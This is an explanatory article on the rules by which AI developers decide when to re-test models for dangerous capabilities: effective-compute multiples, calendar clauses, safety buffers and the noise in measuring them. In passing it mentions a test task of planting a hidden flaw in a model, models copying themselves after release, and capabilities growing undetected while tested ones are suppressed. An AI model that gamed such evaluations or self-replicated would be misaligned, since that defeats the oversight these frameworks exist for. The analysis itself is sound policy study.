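# When AI developers must re-test a model: triggers based on effective compute and post-training gains

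## What is a re-assessment trigger, and what does it measure?

A re-assessment trigger is a rule stating how much an AI model may change before its developer has to test it again for dangerous capabilities. For example, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required the company to fully assess any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that description if its effective compute was at least four times that of the earlier model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is roughly a model's performance restated as an amount of training computation.

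Anthropic adopted this pair of conditions in October 2024 and kept them until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around regular public risk reports. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no fixed multiple. The 2025 rule is still the best example to study because nearly all of its details are public.

The policy is a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to what it finds. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, the first in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says they laid a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

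The basic form is a conditional promise. In Anthropic's original design, if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company had to apply stricter safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). That level is called a capability threshold. One threshold in the 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If a model crossed the weapons threshold, the company had to guard harder against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

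Deciding which side of a threshold a model is on takes what Anthropic called a comprehensive assessment. In the 2025 version it had four parts:

- a map of the most likely threats: who might cause harm, by what route, and which missing skill in the model currently stops them;
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacks that skill;
- elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, which included testing versions without trained refusals and allowing for the tools and expert prompting a realistic attacker would have;
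- an informal forecast of how far the results would improve before the next round.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had exceeded it. Anthropic recorded its findings in a written report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

Testing a model is slow, skilled work, and developers would like to do it once, just before release. But a model keeps changing both before and after release. During training it becomes more capable week by week, and its weights can already be stolen. METR points out that merely possessing a dangerous model is a risk if security is weak. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) also worried about overshooting, where a model can pass a threshold during training before anyone has checked.

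People can get better at using a model after its release, even if its weights stay the same. Users discover new prompts, and engineers build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and work through a long task. In a passage of its framework that METR reproduces, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic tried to leave a margin in case a customer or a thief improves a model in the months after testing, but conceded that such effects are very hard to estimate.

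A model changes continuously, but testing it continuously would be too expensive. A re-assessment trigger instead requires a new test once the model has changed by a set amount. Measuring that change must cost less than running the test.

### Effective compute and post-training gains

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More training compute generally makes a model better, as do better training methods, and effective compute combines both in a single measure. A model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that a fixed baseline method would need to match its performance.

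A developer that doubles its training compute and also doubles what it gets from each operation has quadrupled its effective compute. Efficiency counts here as it would in a car. If a new engine can travel 800 kilometres on 40 litres of petrol and the old engine needed 80, then 40 litres in the new car are equivalent to 80 in the old one. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a weighted set of tests in areas such as coding and science, and it called the method an open research question.

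Post-training gains are the capability added after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They come from fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning, better prompts, tools and scaffolding. These gains can be large even though the pretraining hasn't changed, just as an accountant who takes a short course and gets a spreadsheet, a checklist and an assistant might finish a week's work in a morning with the same general education.

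Anthropic meant to track effective compute during pretraining, which could miss much of these later gains. The rule therefore had both a compute clause, which triggers a re-assessment at a set multiple of effective compute, and a calendar clause, which triggers one after a set number of months. Anthropic acknowledged that it counted months because it had no metric for the gains themselves. Months are a crude substitute, since six months of rapid progress count the same as six months of little progress.

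Raw compute is easier to measure than effective compute, and outsiders have some hope of estimating it, but it doesn't account for better methods. In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that algorithms improve each year by roughly the equivalent of a 2.8-fold increase in compute. On that figure, two models trained a year apart with the same raw compute would differ by nearly a factor of three in effective compute, and a rule based on raw compute would show no difference between them.

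Testing at each release has a different problem, because a release is a commercial event. Some releases are minor revisions that hardly justify weeks of expert time, and a model used only inside the company may never have a release date. A developer can instead measure effective compute for any saved copy of a model, including one halfway through training.

Like Anthropic, other developers based their triggers on both growth and time. METR records that the South Korean company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold, with the amount of computing as one possible indicator. Microsoft committed to a lighter check at least every six months to detect progress in fine-tuning and tools.

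Effective compute is the better measure, but it depends on how the developer chooses and weights the tests. Outsiders therefore mostly have to take the developer's word on whether a model has reached 4x.

### The six pieces of a trigger

Every re-assessment trigger has six parts, and two triggers with the same headline number can differ greatly in the other five.

| Piece | What it fixes | Anthropic's rule of 2025 |
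|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | What counts as change | Effective compute in risk-relevant areas; post-training gains, counted in months |
| Size of the step | How much change is enough | 4x, or six months |
| Baseline model | The starting point for measuring growth | The last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment |
| Action required | What the developer must then do | A comprehensive assessment; below the bar, no further testing |
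| Deadline | How soon | "Ideally" within about a month |
| Safety buffer | How far below a capability threshold the warning comes | No figure; the model must be "sufficiently" below |

The 4x step was a default. If an assessment put a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a 4x increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready. The officer could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither clause required one. In 2023, Anthropic had suggested that more dangerous capability levels might require testing at every doubling of effective compute.

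Whether a trigger fires depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Suppose a developer releases a series of models, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If the baseline is the previous release, growth is always 1.5x and a 4x trigger never fires. If it is the last model assessed, growth reaches 1.5x, 2.25x, 3.4x and then 5.1x, so the fourth model fires the trigger. Anthropic's rule used the last model assessed, so a series of small increases could still lead to a re-assessment. The newly assessed model then becomes the baseline, so a trigger limits growth between assessments but not total growth.

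When the trigger fires, the developer must test the model, but the trigger alone doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. For a model below the threshold, Anthropic stated that "no further testing is necessary". The trigger therefore also lets a developer skip thorough testing, and that decision depends heavily on the preliminary automated tests. If those tests give a figure of 3x when the true figure is 5x, the developer won't run the thorough tests that might expose the mistake, at least until the calendar clause requires them.

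The deadline was soft. Anthropic wrote that testing and the decision on it "should ideally be concluded within about a month" of the model's reaching the threshold, and it did not require a pause in training in the meantime. The policy was also vague about how often to check whether a model had reached the threshold, committing Anthropic to preliminary assessments "routinely". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objected to that word and asked for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that they did not understand the complaint. It does seem minor for the calendar clause, since anybody can count six months. It matters more for the compute clause, because a fourfold increase triggers an assessment only once somebody has measured it.

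The safety buffer, the margin by which a warning test sits below the capability threshold, has to cover growth before the next assessment. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a test at every 4x increase in effective compute and aimed for a 6x buffer. If the capability threshold is at 6 units of effective compute, the warning test is set to trigger at 1. In the worst case, a model measures just under 1 and passes. By the next test it has grown fourfold, to just under 4, and triggers the warning. It is then at about two-thirds of the threshold, which leaves room for effective compute to grow by a further factor of 1.5 if training continues during the evaluation. With a 3x buffer, the same model would have crossed the threshold before the second test. This calculation holds only if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and people do not add much capability through prompts and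 tools between tests.

By 2025 Anthropic had dropped the numerical buffer, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer a model needed. Instead, the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", a judgement supported by the informal forecasts in the comprehensive assessment. This position is more honest, given how little anyone could say about the true margin. But the step between assessments is still a number, so nobody can calculate whether it fits within a buffer defined only in words.

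Re-assessment triggers are especially hard to apply to AI research automation, meaning the share of AI research and engineering done by AI systems and the resulting speed-up. This automation can increase a little with each new model, tool or change in how researchers work, so there may be no single release at which it clearly begins. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company liked.

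## What did the first frameworks require in 2023 and 2024?

Anthropic's 2025 rule developed from a stricter one that the company adopted on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May. All three companies tied their tests to growth in effective compute, but each chose a different multiple. All three have since revised their rules.

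| Framework | Compute clause | Calendar clause | Safety buffer | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x, even in mid-training | Every three months | 6x | "Will conduct" the tests; "aimed to set" the buffer |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Above 2x, or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" | None for tests; monthly risk reports | No figure | "Will be running" tests "as often as needed" |
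| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6x | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | At least 6x or three months | "Aiming to evaluate" |

The rules resemble each other partly because the companies shared an adviser. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, later renamed METR, for substantial advice. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists METR in its acknowledgements and cites the two earlier documents.

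### How often the companies had to test

Anthropic sorted its models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic tested its models for the abilities of the next level up.

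Anthropic said it "will conduct" these tests after every 4x jump in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. One training run can include more than one 4x jump, and a rule that applied only to finished models would not require the earlier tests. For example, if Anthropic trained a model with 16 times the effective compute of the last one it tested, it would have to test a partly trained copy at 4x and the finished model at 16x.

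Partly trained models are hard to test because they have not yet had the fine-tuning that makes a model useful, and Anthropic warned that performance may not rise linearly with compute during a training run. It committed to fine-tuning these models for the tests and relied on the safety buffer to cover what the tests missed.

OpenAI worded its rule more loosely. It would run evaluations before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". This "would include" any increase above 2x in effective compute. The 2x increase was therefore an example of a change big enough to matter, and OpenAI could not satisfy the rule just by testing at each doubling.

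OpenAI's other trigger for tests was a "major algorithmic breakthrough", which it did not define. Effective compute already counts better algorithms, but the breakthrough clause could require a test when the measured growth did not. A new technique may exist for months before anyone uses it in a large training run, and it may improve one dangerous skill while barely changing a general score.

OpenAI's framework required its Preparedness team to send a monthly risk report to an internal advisory group, the company's leaders and the board, any of whom could change the schedule. The reports might well have prompted new tests, but the framework did not require tests for each report or at any other fixed interval.

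Google was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every 6x increase in effective compute "and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". The last phrase could mean every three calendar months, as in Anthropic's rule, or whatever amount of progress normally takes three months, which someone would have to measure. Google did not explain which it meant. The schedule was still a plan in May 2024, and Google hoped to have the framework in place by early 2025.

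### Why 2x, 4x and 6x?

None of the three documents derives its number. Slow testing and the risk of overshooting are reasons to choose a moderate step, but not reasons to choose 4x over 3x or 5x.

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in a forum post, *RSPs are pauses done right*. One reader wondered whether proper testing during training would be too slow or expensive, and another commenter replied by citing the 4x and three-month rule. Someone then asked why Anthropic had picked 4x, but nobody in the thread gave a reason.

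Google at least translated its step into something more familiar. A footnote gives a rough estimate that 6x in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. A common rule of thumb leads to about the same figure. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, and developers often increase the two together. If both grow by the same factor, that factor is the square root of the growth in compute:

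√6 ≈ 2.4

By the same rule, Anthropic's 4x step corresponds to a model twice as large, and OpenAI's 2x step to one about 1.4 times as large. Because all the steps are ratios, each one adds more computation than the last. For example, going from 1 unit to 4 adds 3 units, and going from 16 to 64 adds 48.

The choice of step size also greatly affects the workload. Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, a 2x step requires about six rounds of tests, a 4x step three and a 6x step two. Companies seem to have chosen these numbers by judging how many rounds a team could manage and how much surprise they would tolerate. That is a reasonable way to start, as long as nobody treats the numbers as measured safety limits.

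Governments were writing guidance in the same months. Google's framework cites the British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* among its sources for the idea of responsible capability scaling, which means matching safeguards to a model's abilities. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank paper comparing government guidance with company policy, tentatively suggested placing the ASL-3 threshold two orders of magnitude below the ASL-4 threshold, measured as risk before any safeguards. A wide gap between levels would leave room for more rounds of tests, but a hundredfold difference in risk has no agreed equivalent in effective compute, so the suggestion could not determine how often to test.

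### How the buffer was meant to fit the interval

A buffer has to cover at least the growth between two rounds of tests. Anthropic set its testing interval at a 4x increase in effective compute and its buffer at 6x, so that training could continue during the tests.

Google set its safety buffer equal to its testing interval. It planned warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold. Passing a test means the model can do the worrying task. The buffer covers one full interval but includes no extra margin for the weeks the testing takes. Google stated its buffer in months of fine-tuning as well as in compute, while Anthropic gave its figure in effective compute alone and said only that higher safety levels might need a more cautious buffer to allow for progress in post-training.

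OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a numerical buffer. It rated each area of risk from "low" to "critical", and if it expected a model to reach "high" without safeguards, it promised to tighten security by the time the model got there. This could give more warning than a fixed margin, since a good forecast can cover more than one step ahead, but it could give less if the forecast was wrong.

A multiple such as 6x is easier to state than to turn into a test, as Anthropic's draft test of autonomy shows. It used tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The draft gave five placeholder examples, including adding a feature to web software and fine-tuning an open model to contain a hidden flaw. Each attempt had a computing budget of about $1,000, roughly what an expert would cost for eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing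 half the tasks triggered the warning.

Anthropic described the 50% mark as a conservative choice that put the safety buffer into practice. Yet it offered no evidence that a model at 50% would need six times more effective compute to become dangerous, which would have required knowing how quickly the pass rate rises with compute. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic defined the ASL-3 level of autonomy itself as a 50% success rate on the same tasks. The only apparent source of the sixfold gap was the generous rule that one success in ten attempts counted as a pass.

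### What counted as the model's ability

Besides setting a trigger for testing, the companies had to say how hard testers should try to elicit dangerous abilities. Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it had a dangerous ability or could gain one through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that includes any dangerous ability a thief could add for under $1 million. The 1% figure defined what counted as dangerous and did not commit Anthropic to spending 1% of the training budget on elicitation in each round of testing.

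Anthropic observed that anyone could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of its training cost, so under this definition refusals were likely to be irrelevant to whether a model was ASL-3. The tests therefore had to measure all of the model's knowledge and abilities, including those its refusals would normally block.

OpenAI similarly planned to test base models with carefully tailored prompts, as well as versions without safeguards that were fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Google counted any ability that a model could gain from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. Neither company quantified the effort involved.

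### What happened after a warning

Anthropic's policy was by far the most specific about what a failed test would set in motion. If safeguards for the next level already existed, the company had to activate them before training continued. If they did not, it had to pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. From there the policy covered four cases:

- If the model was safely further away than the 6x buffer implied, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before training resumed.
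- A model close to the next level would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already crossed the line during training, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would meet to decide whether to delete them.
- If a model already in use turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

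Google left itself more freedom. If a model set off the warning tests, Google would make a "response plan". If safeguards were not ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or it could take other measures, such as writing a more precise warning test. OpenAI based its limits on the risk that remained after safeguards. It could deploy only models rated "medium" or below, and continue developing only those rated "high" or below.

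### The early criticisms

Much of the first debate took place in the comments under Hubinger's post. The reader who asked about the 4x step also thought it was too coarse. They wrote that it "could hide a lot" at very large scales, and that they would be very keen to know what a model with three times the training compute of GPT-4 could do. If GPT-4 were the baseline, the compute clause alone would not yet require a test of such a model.

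Hubinger addressed the wider worry in a reply to a different critic. He advised developers to keep testing while the next generation of models is in training, so that any warning comes as early as possible. He also proposed strict limits on how far a company may scale beyond the last model that tests have shown to be safe. The scheme would then work as long as progress is at least "marginally continuous". An extremely abrupt jump might defeat it, but he thought such a jump was unlikely.

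That critic had also questioned an assumption more basic than the size of the step, that models will become capable enough to trigger a warning test while they are still safe to have. Hubinger agreed that the approach depends on this. He argued that a suitable threshold should exist, since a company can set it at any level of ability, and that the hard part is finding it in advance. The critic remained unwilling to rely on anyone's intuition that the existential risk was below 1% for each tenfold increase in compute. They pointed out that a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, and they wanted a moratorium until the world had agreed on acceptable policies.

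Another commenter noted that Anthropic had not addressed a model that jumps two safety levels at once, or one that reaches the next level without any detectable sign. The procedure for a model that has already passed a threshold partly covers the two-level jump, but only once someone has noticed it.

The same commenter doubted that testers would find the best ways to draw out a model's abilities. Testers who hadn't thought of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, might have missed whole capabilities. Hubinger replied that testing for capabilities was "mostly a solved problem in theory" and needed good implementation. The commenter thought this overstated, because to rule out misuse, testers would need methods as effective as any that people might invent later. The commenter had the stronger case. Anthropic itself conceded in its policy that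 it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

Another objection was that a model could gain abilities after release. One commenter imagined a team that has a month to test a finished model and finds that it cannot copy itself. The company releases the model, other people build better tools for it and gather training data to help AI systems earn money, and soon the model can easily copy itself. The three-month clause was the natural protection against this, but Anthropic promised those tests "during model training and fine-tuning", so it is unclear whether a model already released would be tested. Hubinger replied that he had never claimed such policies were enough on their own.

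Hubinger and a commenter also disagreed about whether it matters which abilities a company tests. Hubinger expected most dangerous abilities to rise together, so that testing almost any of them would give a warning, though he admitted that they might also all arrive together. The commenter replied that the link would weaken once companies were trying to pass the tests, because they would try to suppress the tested abilities while others could keep growing undetected.

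The objection to Google's framework was that it repeatedly used "aim" and never "commit", so the company would break no promise by testing at 10x instead of every 6x. In partial defence, Google was open that the framework was exploratory and based on preliminary research, and it expected to have it in place well before the risks became real. Anthropic's "will conduct" was firmer, but in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, the company could loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the 4x step but extended the three-month interval to six months.

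## How is growth in effective compute measured?

A developer can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, but it can't count effective compute directly. Effective compute is the amount of computation an older method would have needed to do equally well, and usually nobody has trained a model with the older method to find out. Developers have to infer the amount from test scores.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". It planned to measure this on its weighted set of coding, science and similar tests, but the method was still "an open research question". The company said it might later switch to a similar metric.

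Researchers estimate growth in effective compute by training smaller models and extending the trend. The most direct measurement would be to retrain the baseline model with four times the compute and compare it with the new one, but that would cost four times as much as the original training run and would only show whether the new model needs testing.

### Fitting the curve

Neither Anthropic nor Google set out a procedure in its policy, but independent researchers generally work like this:

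1. Train a family of models at several sizes with the same method, so that they differ only in the amount of compute.
2. Score each one on the chosen tests, plot the scores against the logarithm of training compute, and fit a line.
3. Test the new model and find the point on the line with the same score. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute.
4. Divide by the effective compute of the baseline model. The result is K.

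If the line rises by *k* points for every tenfold increase in compute, then

K = 10^(points gained ÷ *k*)

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains efficiency gains as shifts in a line that plots a model's score against compute. A better method moves the line to the left, because a model reaches the same score with less compute. The size of the shift is the method's efficiency gain.

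Patel and Han (2026) published a small version of this exercise in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They collected open training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained models at five compute budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest. At each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of data. They repeated runs with different random starting points and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. To compare two methods, they divided the compute the older one needed for a given score by the least compute at which the newer one reached that score.

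They found that over six years, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives 44x, but when they measured both changes together, the gain was only about 15x, or 1.57x a year. In experiments at MIT, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also found that the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The individual improvements in their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, multiplied to 21.7x, but together they gave 7.9x.

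A developer therefore can't safely calculate K from the gains it has recorded for separate techniques. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. If the gains multiplied fully, eight improvements of 1.2x would give 4.3x, enough to set off a 4x trigger. The actual combined gain might be much smaller, and only a test of the combined model would show whether it is.

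### When one point decides

Suppose the older method gains 10 points on the chosen tests with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that the last fully assessed model scored 60 and a new one scores 66. The formula gives a K of about 4, which is about equal to Anthropic's step. A one-point error in the difference between the scores would change K to about 3.2 or 5, so noise could affect whether the trigger is met.

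The slope of the line is uncertain too. This table shows K for three slopes and three gains in score:

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 6 points | Gain of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2x | 5.6x | 7.5x |
| 10 | 3.2x | 4.0x | 5.0x |
| 12 | 2.6x | 3.2x | 3.8x |

With a slope of 8, all three models need a comprehensive assessment. With a slope of 12, none of them does.

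If a model gets half the questions on a test right, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about one percentage point when the test has 2,500 questions, and more than two points when it has 500. The baseline model's score also has an error. Even if the combined error is only one point, a model whose effective compute has grown 5x will measure below 4x about one time in six. A cautious developer would treat the trigger as met once the top of the error range reached 4x, but Anthropic's compute clause made no allowance for error.

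Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model needed stronger security that was not yet in place, the company would not train another of "comparable or greater" capability, defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. If scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, a one-point error could bring the pause forward to 0.8x or delay it until nearly 1.3x.

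### The tasks, the baseline and the range

K also depends on how the developer weights the tests. If a model gains 10 points in coding and 2 in science, with a slope of 10 for both, equal weights give an average gain of 6 points and a K of 4x. K is 2.8x if coding counts for 30% of the total, and 5.8x if it counts for 70%. For coding alone, K is 10x, which all three averages hide. This matters because capability thresholds concern particular dangers, and a large gain in one skill may be enough to cross one.

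Real models are uneven in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its place on the scale predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. The scale was a good guide on average, but a developer that weighted its tests towards coding would have calculated a larger K for the Claude models than one that weighted them towards images.

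The choice of baseline matters more because some improvements make the line steeper as well as shifting it to the left. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The same improvement can therefore increase effective compute by a larger factor in a larger model.

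The apparent rate of progress depends on what the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

The choice of scaling line could easily change whether a trigger fires. Suppose an old training method gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and a new one gains 15. A developer already using the new method increases compute 2.5x and gains 6 points. That gain equals a 4x increase in effective compute on the old method's line, but only 2.5x on the new method's line. Anthropic's definition refers to the baseline model's training compute, which suggests using the line for that model's own method. If so, the company would have to fit a new line whenever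 it assessed a model trained in a different way.

A new model is also usually more capable than any model used to fit the line, so the developer must extend the line beyond its data. Gundlach and colleagues extended theirs more than ten-thousandfold, and they warned that their multiples could be sensitive to small errors in estimating how the LSTM improves with scale.

Scores also flatten out near the top of a test, which Ho and colleagues allowed for with an S-shaped curve. On this curve, a one-point error in the score changes K by a factor of about 1.3 in the middle of the test, but more than threefold at a score of 95%. Developers therefore need tests that are hard enough for the new model, and they must replace the tests and refit the curve as models improve.

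### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers call the yearly gain from better methods algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data. Anthropic's 2025 estimate of 2.8x a year came from a study published in 2024. Newer work has not settled on a figure:

| Source | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |
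| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to the compute budgets of 2023 | 2.1x | Depends on the reference model |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores and training compute of released models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | The author's best guess, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The slope explains most of the wide range in the third row. Ho and colleagues had enough data to fit it for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's openly available Llama. On the researchers' own scale, the slope was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the progress, so the estimated rate of improvement in methods was much higher with the Llama 3.1 slope (about 20x a year) than with the Llama 2 slope (4x). Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave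 it out.

Patel and Han's narrow range reflects the variation between their runs, but they expected the true uncertainty about model recipes to be larger. They also expected very different figures from other benchmarks, such as coding tests.

The highest estimates tend to measure how quickly later models catch up with a level already reached. One example is the forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. A commenter thought it reasonable to say that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls 16× to 26× a year, but thought those figures overstated progress in algorithms. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models the effects of AI automation, notes that effective compute doesn't distinguish catching up from advancing the frontier.

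The difference matters for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT is no more capable than its teacher, despite an apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. A trigger based on test scores would correctly give it a K of about 1x, while one that multiplied training compute by assumed efficiency gains could produce a very inaccurate figure.

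Estimates that agree may not support one another, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, another forum post, discusses three estimates of roughly 3x or 4x a year, including a guess by Amodei in 2025. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one.

The estimates disagree too much for a developer to skip the tests and multiply its raw compute by a standard yearly gain. If a new model used the same raw compute as a baseline trained a year earlier, its growth in effective compute would fall short of a 4x trigger under the two lower estimates in the table and reach it under the two higher ones.

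### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The method was designed for models that improve mainly through pretraining. Since late 2024, many of the largest gains have come from reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve to the science scores of earlier GPT models against their pretraining compute, then finds how much compute would match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The answer was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI took to be o1's starting point, although o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute. Across several models and tests, Epoch AI's central estimate was a tenfold gain, with a range from 1x to 100x.

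Whether such a gain sets off a 4x trigger depends on when the developer measures the model. The result would be close to 1x before reasoning training and about 9x afterwards. Anthropic's wording could support measuring at either point. The rule covered models that were "notably more performant" on automated tests, but in the footnote Anthropic defined effective compute by improvement "from a pretrained model" and planned to track it during pretraining. If the developer measures before reasoning training, only the calendar clause would catch the change, as with gains from fine-tuning and tools.

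A finished reasoning model doesn't have a single K either, because its score depends on how long it may think. Epoch AI studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that extra training and extra thinking contributed about equally to its gain. If the total gain is 10x, each contributes about 3.2x. The same model would then measure 3.2x without extended thinking and 10x with it, and only the second result would trigger a re-test. To compare two models, a developer has to fix their thinking budgets first. For safety, it should probably choose a large budget, since a determined attacker would use one.

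The gain also varies greatly between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mathematics competition as on science questions, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Very high multiples may not correspond to any possible training run, because matching a strong reasoning model by pretraining alone might require more text than anyone has.

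Size and raw compute are now poor guides to K. Google equated its 6x step with a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, but cautioned that effective compute and size have no direct relationship. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was therefore less than 1x in raw compute, but if the scores and average slope that Ho and colleagues published are about right, it was around 28x in effective compute.

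A metric that covers only pretraining could miss even more. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the analysts' newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all the gains over 18 months came after pretraining. If that's true, a pretraining-only metric would have shown no growth in that time.

### Could an outsider check a claimed multiple?

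An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, with the same settings and thinking budgets, and the developer's weights for each test. To fit the line, they would also need the scores and training compute of several models made by one method.

Some of this data exists for open models. In a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader compared published families of models on a common-sense benchmark and calculated an efficiency gain of more than tenfold. Closed models are harder to measure. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models, and too few data points to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok.

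The scores and slopes in Ho and colleagues' paper can be used to roughly estimate the growth in effective compute between Anthropic's models. On the paper's scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget is 0.25 units above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap corresponds to 3.5x growth in effective compute using the slope for Llama 2, 4.0x using the slope for the original Llama, and 8.0x using the slope for Llama 3.1. The public data therefore can't show whether this step would have reached a 4x trigger. The true uncertainty is larger than this range, because the slopes come from another company's models and the benchmarks are not the ones Anthropic would have chosen. An outsider could notice a large understatement, such as a claim of 1.2x when effective compute had grown 50x, but not a smaller one, such as a claim of 3x when it had grown 5x.

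Developers have published definitions but very little data. Neither Anthropic's 2025 policy nor Google's 2024 framework names the tests or provides weights, a fitted slope or an error range. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a report on one of its models, repeats the 4x condition without giving a measurement. The companies probably have better figures internally, since *GATE* describes major AI labs as using effective compute in their strategic planning.

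The Ho paper may be the closest thing to a public method that involved a developer. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, also helped write Google's framework. The researchers released their code, so anyone can rerun the calculation with different benchmarks. A developer could let others rerun the calculation for its own trigger by publishing the curve, the weights and the two scores, without revealing how it trained the model.

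## How are gains after pretraining counted?

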